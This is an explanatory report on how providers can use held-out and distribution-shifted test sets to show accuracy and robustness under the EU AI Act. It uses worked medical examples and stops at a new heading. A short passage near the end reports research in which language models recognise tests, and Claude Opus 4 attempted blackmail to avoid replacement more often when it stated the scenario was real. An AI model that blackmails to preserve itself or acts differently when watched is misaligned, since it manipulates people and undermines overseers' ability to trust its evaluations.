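# Held-out and distribution-shifted test sets as evidence of conformity with the EU AI Act

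## What the AI Act asks test results to show

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants or scoring credit, and AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The provider of a system is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which establishes whether it meets the Act's requirements.

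Accuracy and robustness are among those requirements, and nobody can determine either from a machine-learning system's design. The provider has to run the system on cases with known answers and count the mistakes. A held-out test set consists of such cases that the developers keep out of training and tuning, so that the result estimates performance on new cases. A distribution-shifted test set contains cases from a setting the development data did not cover, such as another hospital, a later year or a different population. Providers also test on inputs they have deliberately degraded.

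A hypothetical product sorts photographs of skin lesions, referring some patients to a dermatologist and clearing the rest. In its held-out test set of 2,000 patients with one lesion each, 200 lesions are melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) and 1,800 are benign. The system detects 190 of the melanomas, a sensitivity (the share of true cases detected) of 95%. It clears 1,530 of the benign lesions, a specificity (the share of non-cases correctly cleared) of 85%. It therefore misses ten melanomas and refers 270 people with benign lesions to a dermatologist.

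### Training, validation and testing data

Article 3 of the Act defines training, validation and testing data by how they are used. Developers use training data to fit the system's learnable parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They use validation data to evaluate the trained system and to tune settings that are not learned in training, such as how long to train or how high a lesion's risk score must be before the software refers the patient. They use testing data for an "independent evaluation" that confirms the expected performance before the system goes on the market.

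The Act uses "validation" for a step of development, which can mislead readers because medical researchers often use the word for the final check on new patients. If a provider reports 95% sensitivity on validation data, its engineers
used the same data to guide development. Such figures tend to be too high, because the engineers kept whichever version did best on those particular patients. Article 3 also lets a provider take the validation set from the training set, but gives no such permission for testing data.

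The Act does not define "independent". At the least, the test cases must have had no influence on the system, so there can be no leakage (any route by which information about test cases reaches development). But Article 3 does not require a different organisation to run the test or a different hospital to supply the patients. A provider could photograph 10,000 people at one clinic, set aside the images of a random 2,000, and fairly call the later test result on those images independent. Other articles set requirements that make this plan look weak.

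### What the Act demands of the tests

Article 9, on risk management, requires in paragraph 8 that the provider test the system before placing it on the market, and earlier in development where appropriate, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that fit the intended purpose. A metric is a way of scoring, such as sensitivity. An acceptance threshold is the minimum result, fixed before the test, that the system must reach. If the skin-lesion provider chose its threshold after the test, it could pick any sensitivity up to 95% and claim a pass. Passing a threshold set beforehand is evidence of performance because the system could have failed it.

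The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold". It could mean any limit on a rate, such as a floor on the share of melanomas detected. It could also mean that the provider must show, with a stated degree of confidence, that the true rate among all future patients meets the floor. The two readings differ because a test covers only a sample, and a system that detects 190 of 200 melanomas might detect 186 or 194 of another 200. The stricter reading makes better statistical sense because the test is meant to predict what happens to people who are not in it, but the wording of Article 9 does not require that reading.

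Article 10 sets requirements for the data. The legislators amended it in July 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 10 Data and Data Governance* reproduces the current text. Paragraph 3 requires training, validation and testing sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, all in view of the intended purpose. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Paragraph 4 requires the data to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional circumstances of use, to the extent that the purpose requires it. The one-clinic plan fails here if the provider means to sell across Europe, because its 2,000 patients, though independent of the training data, don't represent the patients the system is meant for.

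Paragraph 3 also allows data sets to have the required characteristics in combination, so that one set makes up for gaps in another. This is sensible for training, since developers pool their sources anyway, but it helps very little with testing. Having photographs of dark skin in the training set does not show how often the finished system errs on dark skin. A provider that relied on this provision to justify a narrow test set might satisfy the letter of Article 10 but would still lack evidence of how the system performs on the cases missing from that set.

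The quality criteria reach further than machine learning. Under paragraph 6, a high-risk system that involves no training at all, such as a set of hand-written rules, must still meet them for its testing data. (The old paragraph 5, on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, has moved to a new Article 4a.)

Article 15 contains the requirements that the tests are supposed to support:

- **15(1)** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's lifecycle.
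- **15(2)** gives the Commission the task of encouraging benchmarks and methods of measurement.
- **15(3)** obliges the provider to declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use.
- **15(4)** requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings.

Commentary based on the Commission's 2021 proposal cites declared accuracy as Article 15(2) and resilience as Article 15(3), each one number lower than in the final Act, because the proposal had no paragraph on benchmarks. Deliberate attacks fall under the final Act's paragraph on cybersecurity, Article 15(5), and need different tests.

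No article sets a number for "appropriate", so the provider of the skin-lesion system has to argue that missing one melanoma in twenty is acceptable for this use. That argument will depend on what happens to patients without the software. Paragraph 3 then makes the result close to a promise, because a clinic that reads "sensitivity 95%, specificity 85%" in the instructions will expect those figures for its own patients, with its own camera.

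Paragraph 4 requires robustness. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, a newsletter article from EU AI Regulation Decoded, argues that accuracy on a held-out split is no evidence of robustness, because the split shares the training data's collection process, preprocessing and assumptions. This is true of an ordinary random split. The article also reads paragraph 4 as a rule about how the whole system behaves when something around the model goes wrong, such as a malformed data feed. The paragraph's mention of backup and fail-safe plans supports this reading. Blurring the test photographs and running them again therefore covers only part of what 15(4) requires. It tests how the classifier handles a bad photograph, but not whether the software detects that the photograph is bad and requests another.

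### Who checks the results, and from when

Conformity assessment follows one of two routes. Under internal control, the provider examines its own quality management system and technical documentation (the file that describes the AI system and its tests) and declares the AI system compliant. On the other route, a notified body examines them. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity.

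Article 43 sets the conformity assessment procedure for each type of high-risk system. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The provider uses internal control in every area except biometrics, which includes face recognition at a distance. For biometric systems, the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications, and otherwise it needs a notified body. So for most systems in Annex III, no outsider has to look at the test results before the product goes on sale.

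AI in regulated products goes through the conformity assessment procedure in the product's own law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now makes the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 9, 10 and 15, part of that assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. For an AI product, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

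Medical devices remain in this group. The amendment moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, where few of the Act's articles apply directly, but it left the two 2017 regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics in Section A. The skin-lesion software is itself a medical device, and under the 2017 rules software that informs a diagnosis generally needs assessment by a notified body. The body that assesses it as a device will therefore also assess its accuracy and robustness under the AI Act. Bodies already designated for devices may do this on certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A body assessing the lesion software would need the designation codes for medical devices (AIP 0111) and for machine learning on images and video (AIH 0204).

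A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, by 2 August 2027. These acts may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where a product law in Section A already gives equal or better protection. For a provider of medical software, device law could then replace some of the testing duties described here. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the deadline as 2028, but the deadline in the Regulation is 2027.

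The European Union's amendment also postponed the requirements, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, therefore gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The amendment's recitals attribute the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

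A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the skin-lesion provider sold its first licence to a private clinic in July 2028, other private clinics could later buy the same version with no assessment under the AI Act, though device law would still apply. The recitals leave open whether retraining the model on new photographs counts as a significant change of design, which matters a great deal for software that its developers retrain every few months.

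### The state of the standards

Harmonised standards are the Act's main instrument for specifying how much accuracy is enough under Article 15 and how a provider can demonstrate it. They are European standards cited in the Official Journal, and a provider that uses one is presumed to conform with the requirements it covers. In its standardisation request, the European Commission lists those requirements as Articles 9 to 15. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through a joint committee, and the Commission checks each one against the Act before citing it, as its *General FAQ* explains. Using the standards is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use them has to make the whole case for conformity itself.

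The first standard completed was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its citation in the Official Journal on 14 October. The standard governs how a provider organises its work, and following it creates no presumption that the resulting system is accurate.

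The standards for accuracy and robustness are much further behind. At the start of 2026 the two topics shared one draft, prEN 18229-2, the second part of a "trustworthiness framework". The Serbian standards institute ISS records that its comment period closed on 6 January. A month later the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the final working version was about to go to the Commission. In March ISS registered a new Part 3 of the framework, at that point covering transparency and human oversight together. By July *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed Parts 1 to 3 as logging, transparency and human oversight, with no part for accuracy or robustness among its major projects.

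Accuracy and robustness reappeared as separate projects on 4 August 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, lists accuracy as Part 4 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* and robustness as Part 5. StandICT.eu, a project that tracks standards work, also describes Part 4 as covering accuracy alone on its *AI trustworthiness framework* page. None of these entries gives a reason for the split. One guess is that the committee wanted each part to cover a single requirement, so that a dispute over one would not hold up the rest.

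The renumbering has made references to the drafts confusing. DIN's entry for Part 2 still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, although the abstract is about transparency, while StandICT.eu has already renamed it. In documents from before the summer of 2026, "prEN 18229-2" refers to the old combined draft.

| Subject | Document | Last recorded position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
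| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development, July 2026 |
| Quality of data sets | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 |
| Metrics for computer vision | prEN 18281 | Draft for public comment, March 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | New project, August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | New project, August 2026 |

The history of EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the other standards may take. Its public enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and, according to ETUC, too few votes in favour. Citation followed about eight and a half months later. At the same pace, the enquiries on accuracy and robustness would have to close by the middle of March 2027 for the standards to be usable when the Annex III requirements start to apply. That seems optimistic for projects that began in August. The date for medical devices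 leaves more time. The work has been delayed from the beginning. The Commission's research centre, JRC, was already reporting slower progress than expected in 2024, and the "exceptional package of measures" in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) was an attempt to catch up.

Commission guidelines could fill part of the gap. Article 96(1)(a), as amended, requires the Commission to produce guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, but sets no deadline. Separate guidelines on how the Act fits with product law are due by 1 August 2027. Article 15(2) only obliges the Commission to encourage benchmarks. It names no benchmark and sets no pass mark, so a provider cannot cite the paragraph as official backing for the public benchmark it used.

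Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a non-binding guide to robustness for use until the standards are available. The guide refers readers to the old combined draft. Providers can also use methods from existing international standards on classification metrics and the robustness of neural networks, but this gives them no presumption of conformity.

### Three kinds of test and three kinds of shift

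CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the text of prEN 18281 on evaluating computer vision, is the public draft closest to the skin-lesion system. It covers about forty metrics, from plain accuracy to measures of how well a program tracks moving objects. Its opening clause describes the metrics as "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions", and the draft adds that they do not on their own guarantee stable performance across all contexts of use. This caveat applies to every number in a provider's file. For robustness, the draft refers the reader to prEN 18229-2, but that is now the draft on transparency.

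This caveat is why one test is not enough. The 95% and 85% were measured on one version of the software, with 2,000 particular patients and the cameras used to photograph them. Article 15(1) requires consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. Providers use three kinds of test to cover more of the conditions a system meets over that time, although the Act does not name them.

A **held-out test** uses new cases from the same sources as the development data. The test on the 2,000 patients is an example, if they came from the same clinics as the training patients. The result estimates how well the system will perform if nothing changes.

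A **corrupted test** damages the inputs from those cases in a defined way, such as by adding blur or noise, usually at several levels of severity. The provider could blur all 2,000 photographs as a shaky hand would and count the missed melanomas again. The change in the result is the performance drop. Because the lesions are the same, the provider already knows the right answers and can attribute the drop to the blur.

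A **shifted test** uses real cases from another place, period or population, such as patients from a hospital in a country that supplied no training data. It is the most realistic of these tests, but it is also the hardest to interpret because a new hospital differs from the old one in many ways at once.

Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the statistical make-up of the data a system was built on and the data it meets. Statisticians sort shifts by which part of that make-up has changed. Write *x* for the input (the photograph) and *y* for the outcome (melanoma or benign). The probability of meeting a given pair can be factored in two ways:

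P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) · P(*x* | *y*)

Here P(*y* | *x*) is the chance of melanoma given the photograph, and P(*x* | *y*) describes what photographs of melanomas, or of benign lesions, look like.

In a **shift in the inputs**, which statisticians call covariate shift, P(*x*) changes but P(*y* | *x*) does not. Suppose a clinic on a sunny coast sends in far more pictures of sun-damaged skin. Any given picture is as likely to show melanoma as before, but many of the pictures are now of a kind that was rare in training, and the system may be less accurate on them.

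In a **shift in the frequency of outcomes**, P(*y*) changes, but melanomas and benign lesions each look the same as before. Melanomas make up 10% of the test set. Suppose they make up 1% of the lesions at an ordinary family practice. Sensitivity and specificity would stay at the declared 95% and 85%, because each depends on only one class of lesion, but a much smaller share of referred patients would have melanoma. In the test set, the system refers 460 patients, of whom 190, or 41%, have melanoma. Among 2,000 patients at the family practice, 20 would have melanoma. The system would refer 19 of them, along with 297 people with benign lesions, so only 6% of referred patients would have the disease.

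In a **shift in the relation between inputs and outcomes**, P(*y* | *x*) changes, so the correct answer for the same photograph can change. This would happen if pathologists revised their criteria and began to diagnose melanoma in some borderline lesions that they used to call benign. The system would still classify those lesions as benign because it was trained on the old diagnoses. The photographs might look the same as before, so the provider would need new diagnoses to detect the problem and could not rely on monitoring the inputs.

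## Defining the conditions of use and sampling test data from them

Article 10 requires test data to fit the system's intended purpose, which most providers state in a sentence or two. A purpose such as "Sorts photographs of skin lesions for referral to a dermatologist" is too vague to sample from, because it doesn't specify whose skin is photographed, where, by whom or with what camera. Before collecting test data, the provider therefore has to define the conditions of use, meaning the people, places, equipment and period for which it intends the system.

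### From a purpose to a population

The provider should first define the unit it wants to count. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), which also uses melanoma detection as its example, suggests dividing data by patient rather than by image, because the result is then more informative about performance on new patients. For the lesion software, one unit is one visit by one patient with one lesion.

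Next come the attributes that could affect the result, with the range of each and how often each value will occur. The lesion provider might write down the following for its first year on sale:

| Attribute | Range | Expected share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Family practices in Germany, Spain and Poland | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| Patient | Adults with light, medium or dark skin | 70%, 25%, 5% |
| Camera | Two phone models with a clip-on lens | 60%, 40% |
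| Operator | Nurse or doctor, after an hour's training | 80%, 20% |
| Period | All twelve months | 35% in June to August |
| Lesion | Any pigmented lesion, except under nails or on scars | 1% melanoma |

How often each condition occurs in use matters as much as the range of conditions. A draft standard on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC (2025), describes a "domain" of use by attributes with bounds, categories and expected distributions. One of its examples is a German speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women. If 80% of the speakers are men, the measured performance can change even though the developers planned for every kind of voice present. The draft treats this as a robustness concern.

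Providers tend to overlook the person using the system when they define its conditions of use. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy in the lab, but with less than 35% accuracy when people presented the same sort of problem in conversation. A test that uses tidy case descriptions doesn't measure the user's effect on accuracy.

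Exclusions need the closest scrutiny. The lesion provider may exclude lesions under nails, but a nurse in a hurry will eventually photograph one. The exclusion is justified only if the software rejects such pictures or staff reliably avoid submitting them, and the provider can test both. Otherwise, the excluded cases belong in the population from which the test data are sampled.

The table gives each attribute separately, so it does not show whether Spanish practices mostly use one of the two phones, or whether patients with dark skin mostly live in one country. A description of how to find a case can supply this information. The tester picks a family practice at random from the registers of the three countries, with a chance proportional to its number of patients, and then picks a random week of the year. The case is the first adult who comes in that week with a pigmented lesion, photographed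 by whoever normally does it. Repeating this often enough produces the right combinations without anyone having to list them.

### The argument for random sampling

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a position paper on the draft AI Act, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) base certification on a description of this kind. Nessler and Hochreiter are machine-learning researchers, and Doms works for TÜV Austria, a certification company that stands to gain from compulsory testing.

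A programmer who writes a rule by hand knows what it does, but training adjusts millions of numbers at once, and a slightly different starting point can produce a very different model. A system that handles three or four photographs correctly may therefore fail on another that lies between them, and analysis can rule this out only for very simple models. For other models, the remaining option is to test on a sample, and the result applies to future use if the tester draws the sample at random from the cases the system will handle.

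Nessler and colleagues conclude that a provider needs three things:

- **A defined distribution.** Nobody can write a formula for every photograph a clinic might take, so they accept a description in words of how to gather one case at a time. People who know the field but did not build the system should all understand it the same way.
- **Minimum performance requirements based on risk.** Engineers usually treat the likelihood of a failure as a given when they assess risk. Here the provider sets it as a target. If the risk analysis tolerates missing at most one melanoma in ten, the system needs a sensitivity of at least 90%.
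- **A random test.** The tester draws independent cases from the defined distribution after training has ended, and compares the result with the requirements.

A test set can provide some evidence of representativeness without a random draw from a defined distribution, so they go a little too far in calling the phrase "sufficiently representative" meaningless without one. Suppose the lesion provider hand-picks 2,000 patients so that age, sex and skin tone match the national figures. That is better evidence than 2,000 patients from one clinic, but the match covers only the attributes the provider thought of. The hand-picked patients may have sharper photographs than usual, or more obvious lesions, and no statistic would show it. Random selection also balances the unlisted attributes, apart from chance error, and the size of that error can be calculated. A matched sample has no such margin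 of error, so its representativeness depends on the judgement of whoever picked the patients.

The demand to sample after training is more of a precaution. If the provider had drawn 2,000 patients at random last year and locked the data away, the result would be just as valid for last year's population. But patients who first visit the clinic after training cannot have influenced the model, and an auditor can check the date of a visit more easily than a provider's promise that the data stayed locked away. The three also oppose certifying systems on a fixed test set, because its contents would eventually reach the developers.

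### Cost, rare cases and the wording of the Act

Random sampling requires many cases when the outcome is rare. If 1% of visits involve a melanoma, a random sample of 2,000 visits will contain about 20, and each one the software misses lowers the measured sensitivity by about five percentage points. To find 200 melanomas, the provider would need about 20,000 visits and a reliable diagnosis for each, including visits for harmless-looking moles that doctors would not normally remove.

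There are also no users to sample before launch. The provider can ask clinics to run the software on real patients' photographs without showing anyone the results. But the clinics that agree probably have better equipment and more motivated staff than the rest.

Nessler and colleagues concede that the effort may be very large but consider it unavoidable for many applications. They allow synthetic cases for part of the test, or a controlled departure from independence, if the provider has a strong mathematical argument for the specific application. Such an argument would be hard to make for synthetic photographs of melanomas, because the provider would need photographs of real melanomas to show that the software errs equally often on both.

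Random samples can also miss rare dangers. If a dangerous kind of lesion appears in one in 5,000 visits, there is a 67% chance that 2,000 random visits include none. Testers therefore want to oversample such cases. The position paper accepts this too, provided the tester adjusts the performance measures to match. Oversampling is still random sampling as long as the tester knows how much more likely each case was to be selected. By contrast, a folder of difficult photographs that a dermatologist has collected over the years makes a useful extra test, but the failure rate on it can't be converted into a failure rate among patients.

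The legal phrase "sufficiently representative" is imprecise, and the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, never mentions random sampling. A provider can therefore comply without a random sample, and an assessor who refused a file only because it lacked one would be going beyond the Article.

Paragraph 2 requires the provider's data governance to cover how the provider collected the data, what it assumed they represent, and which gaps remain. So the provider must be able to describe its sampling process even if it was not random. A European standard could make the requirement stricter. The scope of CEN/CENELEC's draft prEN 18284, *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, covers test data and includes metrics and a methodology for assessing representativeness.

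The position paper is right about the statistics, but it describes a stricter law than the AI Act. Its ideal is still a useful reference point. If a provider describes the random sample it would ideally have drawn and lists each way its actual sample differs, an assessor has specific differences to examine.

### Sampling designs and their weights

Most practical designs deliberately depart from a simple random sample. The provider then has to weight each case so that the groups it oversampled count for less.

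| Design | How the provider collects cases | Weight of each case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Every eligible visit has the same chance | None needed | Few cases of anything rare |
| Stratified | Random visits within each group, in chosen numbers | Group's share of use ÷ its share of the test set | Too many groups leave few cases in each |
| Enriched | Random melanomas and random benign lesions, in chosen numbers | Outcome's share of use ÷ its share of the test set | Needs the diagnosis before selection, so usually relies on records |
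| Later period | Visits after a cut-off date | Season's share of the year ÷ its share of the test set | Covers only the months that have passed |
| Convenience | Whatever an archive or partner can supply | An estimate from recorded attributes | Nobody knows how cases got in |

Suppose the provider wants to examine performance more closely on patients with dark skin, who account for 5% of visits. It gives them 500 of the 2,000 places (25%) in a stratified test set. If specificity is 76% for them and 86% for everyone else, the raw result is 83.5%. Weighting patients with dark skin by 0.2 and the others by 1.27 gives an estimate of 85.5% for the whole market. The raw result is correct for the test set, but the weighted estimate is the one that belongs in the instructions for use as the expected overall specificity.

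Developers often use "stratified sampling" in a different sense. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe its meaning in machine learning as dividing an existing data set so that each part contains the same proportions of, for example, men and women. This preserves whatever proportions the data set already had, so if all the data came from one clinic, the test data will too.

They also point out that stratifying on several properties at once requires either a very large data set or a compromise. The lesion provider's three countries, three skin tones, two cameras and two kinds of operator make 36 groups, or 72 when it separates melanomas from benign lesions. With 72 groups, a test set of 2,000 would have 28 cases per group on average, and many groups would be nearly empty. The usual compromise keeps the proportions of each property right without controlling the proportions of their combinations,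 which can hide poor performance in a group such as Black women.

Data from a later period come closest to what Nessler and colleagues want, because the patients arrive after training ends. But these data cover only the months in which they were collected. If the lesion provider finishes training in December and tests from January to March, its test set will have no photographs of summer skin, although a third of visits will fall in summer. Weighting cannot correct for this because there are no summer photographs to weight.

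Convenience samples are the most common kind of sample and the hardest to correct. The provider can weight the archive's cases until the mix of ages, countries and cameras matches the intended population, but it cannot correct for anything the archive didn't record, such as why a doctor photographed one mole and not another.

### Importance weighting and the prevalence example

All these corrections are cases of importance weighting. Let *L*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the system gets a case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The error rate in use is then a weighted average over the test distribution:

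Error in use = E_test[ *w*(*x*, *y*) · *L*(*x*, *y*) ], where *w*(*x*, *y*) = P_use(*x*, *y*) / P_test(*x*, *y*)

E_test is the average over cases drawn the same way as the test cases. The weight is how many times more often a given kind of case will occur in use than in the test. Nobody can calculate it for whole photographs, so providers rely on simplifying assumptions. If only the inputs have shifted, the weight reduces to P_use(*x*) / P_test(*x*), and if only the frequency of outcomes has shifted, it reduces to P_use(*y*) / P_test(*y*).

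The lesion test set is an enriched sample in which 10% of lesions are melanomas, compared with 1% of lesions seen in family practices. To correct for this, each melanoma gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1, and each benign lesion a weight of 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1. The software correctly classified 190 melanomas and 1,530 benign lesions, an accuracy of 1,720 in 2,000. After weighting, its accuracy is 19 + 1,683 = 1,702 in 2,000.

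| Result | Test set, 10% melanomas | Family practices, 1% melanomas |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.1% |
| Share of referred patients with melanoma | 41% | 6% |
| Share of cleared patients with melanoma | 0.65% | 0.06% |

Accuracy hardly changes because it is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common melanoma is, so here it always lies between 85% and 95%. A provider that declared only accuracy would therefore hide that a smaller share of referrals are melanomas than the test suggested, and that patients the software clears are less likely to have melanoma.

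Importance weighting cannot help where the test set has no cases, as with the missing summer, and it becomes unreliable when a few cases carry much of the weight. Suppose only 20 of the 2,000 test patients had dark skin, and the provider then entered a market where 20% of patients do. Each of the 20 would get a weight of 20, and together they would account for a fifth of the result. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², which here is about 430. The 2,000 weighted patients would therefore give only about as much precision as 430 unweighted ones.

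A wrong assumption about what has shifted is the hardest failure to notice. The prevalence calculation is valid only if benign lesions look the same everywhere. But if the test set came from a hospital, its benign lesions were suspicious enough for a doctor to send them there. Family practices see many plainer moles, so the software might clear 92% of benign lesions there instead of 85%. Nearly 11% of referrals would then be melanomas, rather than 6%. The melanomas could differ too, since family doctors see them earlier, when they are smaller and easier to miss. Neither difference would show up in the calculation, so the provider needs at least some cases from real family practices to check it against.

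### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 at the University of Michigan, and published the results in 2021. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. They found a value of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

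At the alert threshold examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays, and 12% of those alerts were correct. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

The difference in patients was only part of the problem. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset by when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health authorities apply, and removed scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh called Epic's definition of sepsis imprecise, but did not say its analysis was wrong. A warning that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics can look accurate in a test even though it is useless on the ward. The conditions of use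 therefore have to include when the system must give its answer and what staff already know by then.

Later studies showed how much the first model's results depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validation scores ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model performed worse where sepsis and cancer were more common.

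Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They used consecutive patients from the period just after each system switched the model on. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 and higher than the old version's at every site.

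The sites still differed widely. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

These results also show that the prevalence correction can fail. After exclusions, 4.1% of encounters at Michigan involved sepsis, compared with 1.8% at MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland. The model's specificity was 83% at Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth. If the two sites had differed only in how common sepsis was, about 6% of the patients flagged at MetroHealth would have had it. Because specificity was higher there, the actual figure was 20%. Wong and colleagues think that Michigan's patients were more complex, and that the model performs better on sepsis that begins outside the hospital than on sepsis that develops in it.

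On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Those patients are still in the hospital, and a nurse who reads "60% sensitivity" will assume the figure includes them.

The study also doesn't estimate how the model performs at hospitals that don't tune it, because all four sites had tuned it first. The study's definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and live alerts may have prompted some of those orders. If so, the results overstate the model's performance.

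### Retinal screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, had a different problem. In the lab, it detected the disease from photographs of the retina with more than 90% accuracy. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. They studied how it fitted into the clinics' work and did not measure its accuracy again.

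To protect accuracy, the developers had made the system reject photographs below a certain quality. The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Staff told those patients to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections delayed the rest. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) gives a range of 8% to 39% for the share of images rejected in Thailand.

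An accuracy figure that leaves out rejected images describes only the photographs the system accepts. Suppose the lesion software rejected a fifth of all photographs, regardless of diagnosis. Of 200 melanomas, it would assess 160 and detect 152, which is 95% of those it assessed but only 76% of the total. If the clinic refers every patient with a rejected photograph, as in Thailand, 192 of the 200 reach a dermatologist, or 96%. But 576 of the 1,800 people with benign lesions are also referred, and specificity falls from 85% to 68%. A provider should keep rejected images in the test set and count each one according to what happens to the patient.

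The classifier itself performed well in a later prospective study in Thailand's national programme. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that 79% of the patients the classifier flagged had the disease, compared with 76% of those flagged by the retina specialists who reviewed the images. The original lab figure did not reflect the lighting, the pace of work or the internet connection, all of which the provider could have listed as conditions of use.

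### Systems that recognise a test

Even a perfect sample helps only if the system treats test cases as it would treat the same cases in use. An image classifier cannot tell the difference, but a language model may detect that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an area under the curve of 0.83, against 0.92 for people. A model can also behave differently when it states that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. Neither experiment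 involved an ordinary task such as ranking job applications, where a model may have less reason to change its behaviour. A provider that uses a language model to rank applications can reduce the risk by drawing test cases from real applications and sending them through the normal interface, without wording or formatting that marks them as a test.

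## Choosing metrics, thresholds and the size of the test set

Testing on a representative sample gives the provider counts, such as 190 melanomas detected out of 200. To judge whether those counts are good enough, the provider needs a rule that it wrote down before the test. If the lesion provider wants to claim a sensitivity of at least 90%, a suitable rule is that the software passes if it misses no more than 11 of 200 melanomas. The limit is lower than 20, which is 10% of 200, because the claim concerns all future patients and the test covers only a sample.

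### Four choices behind a pass

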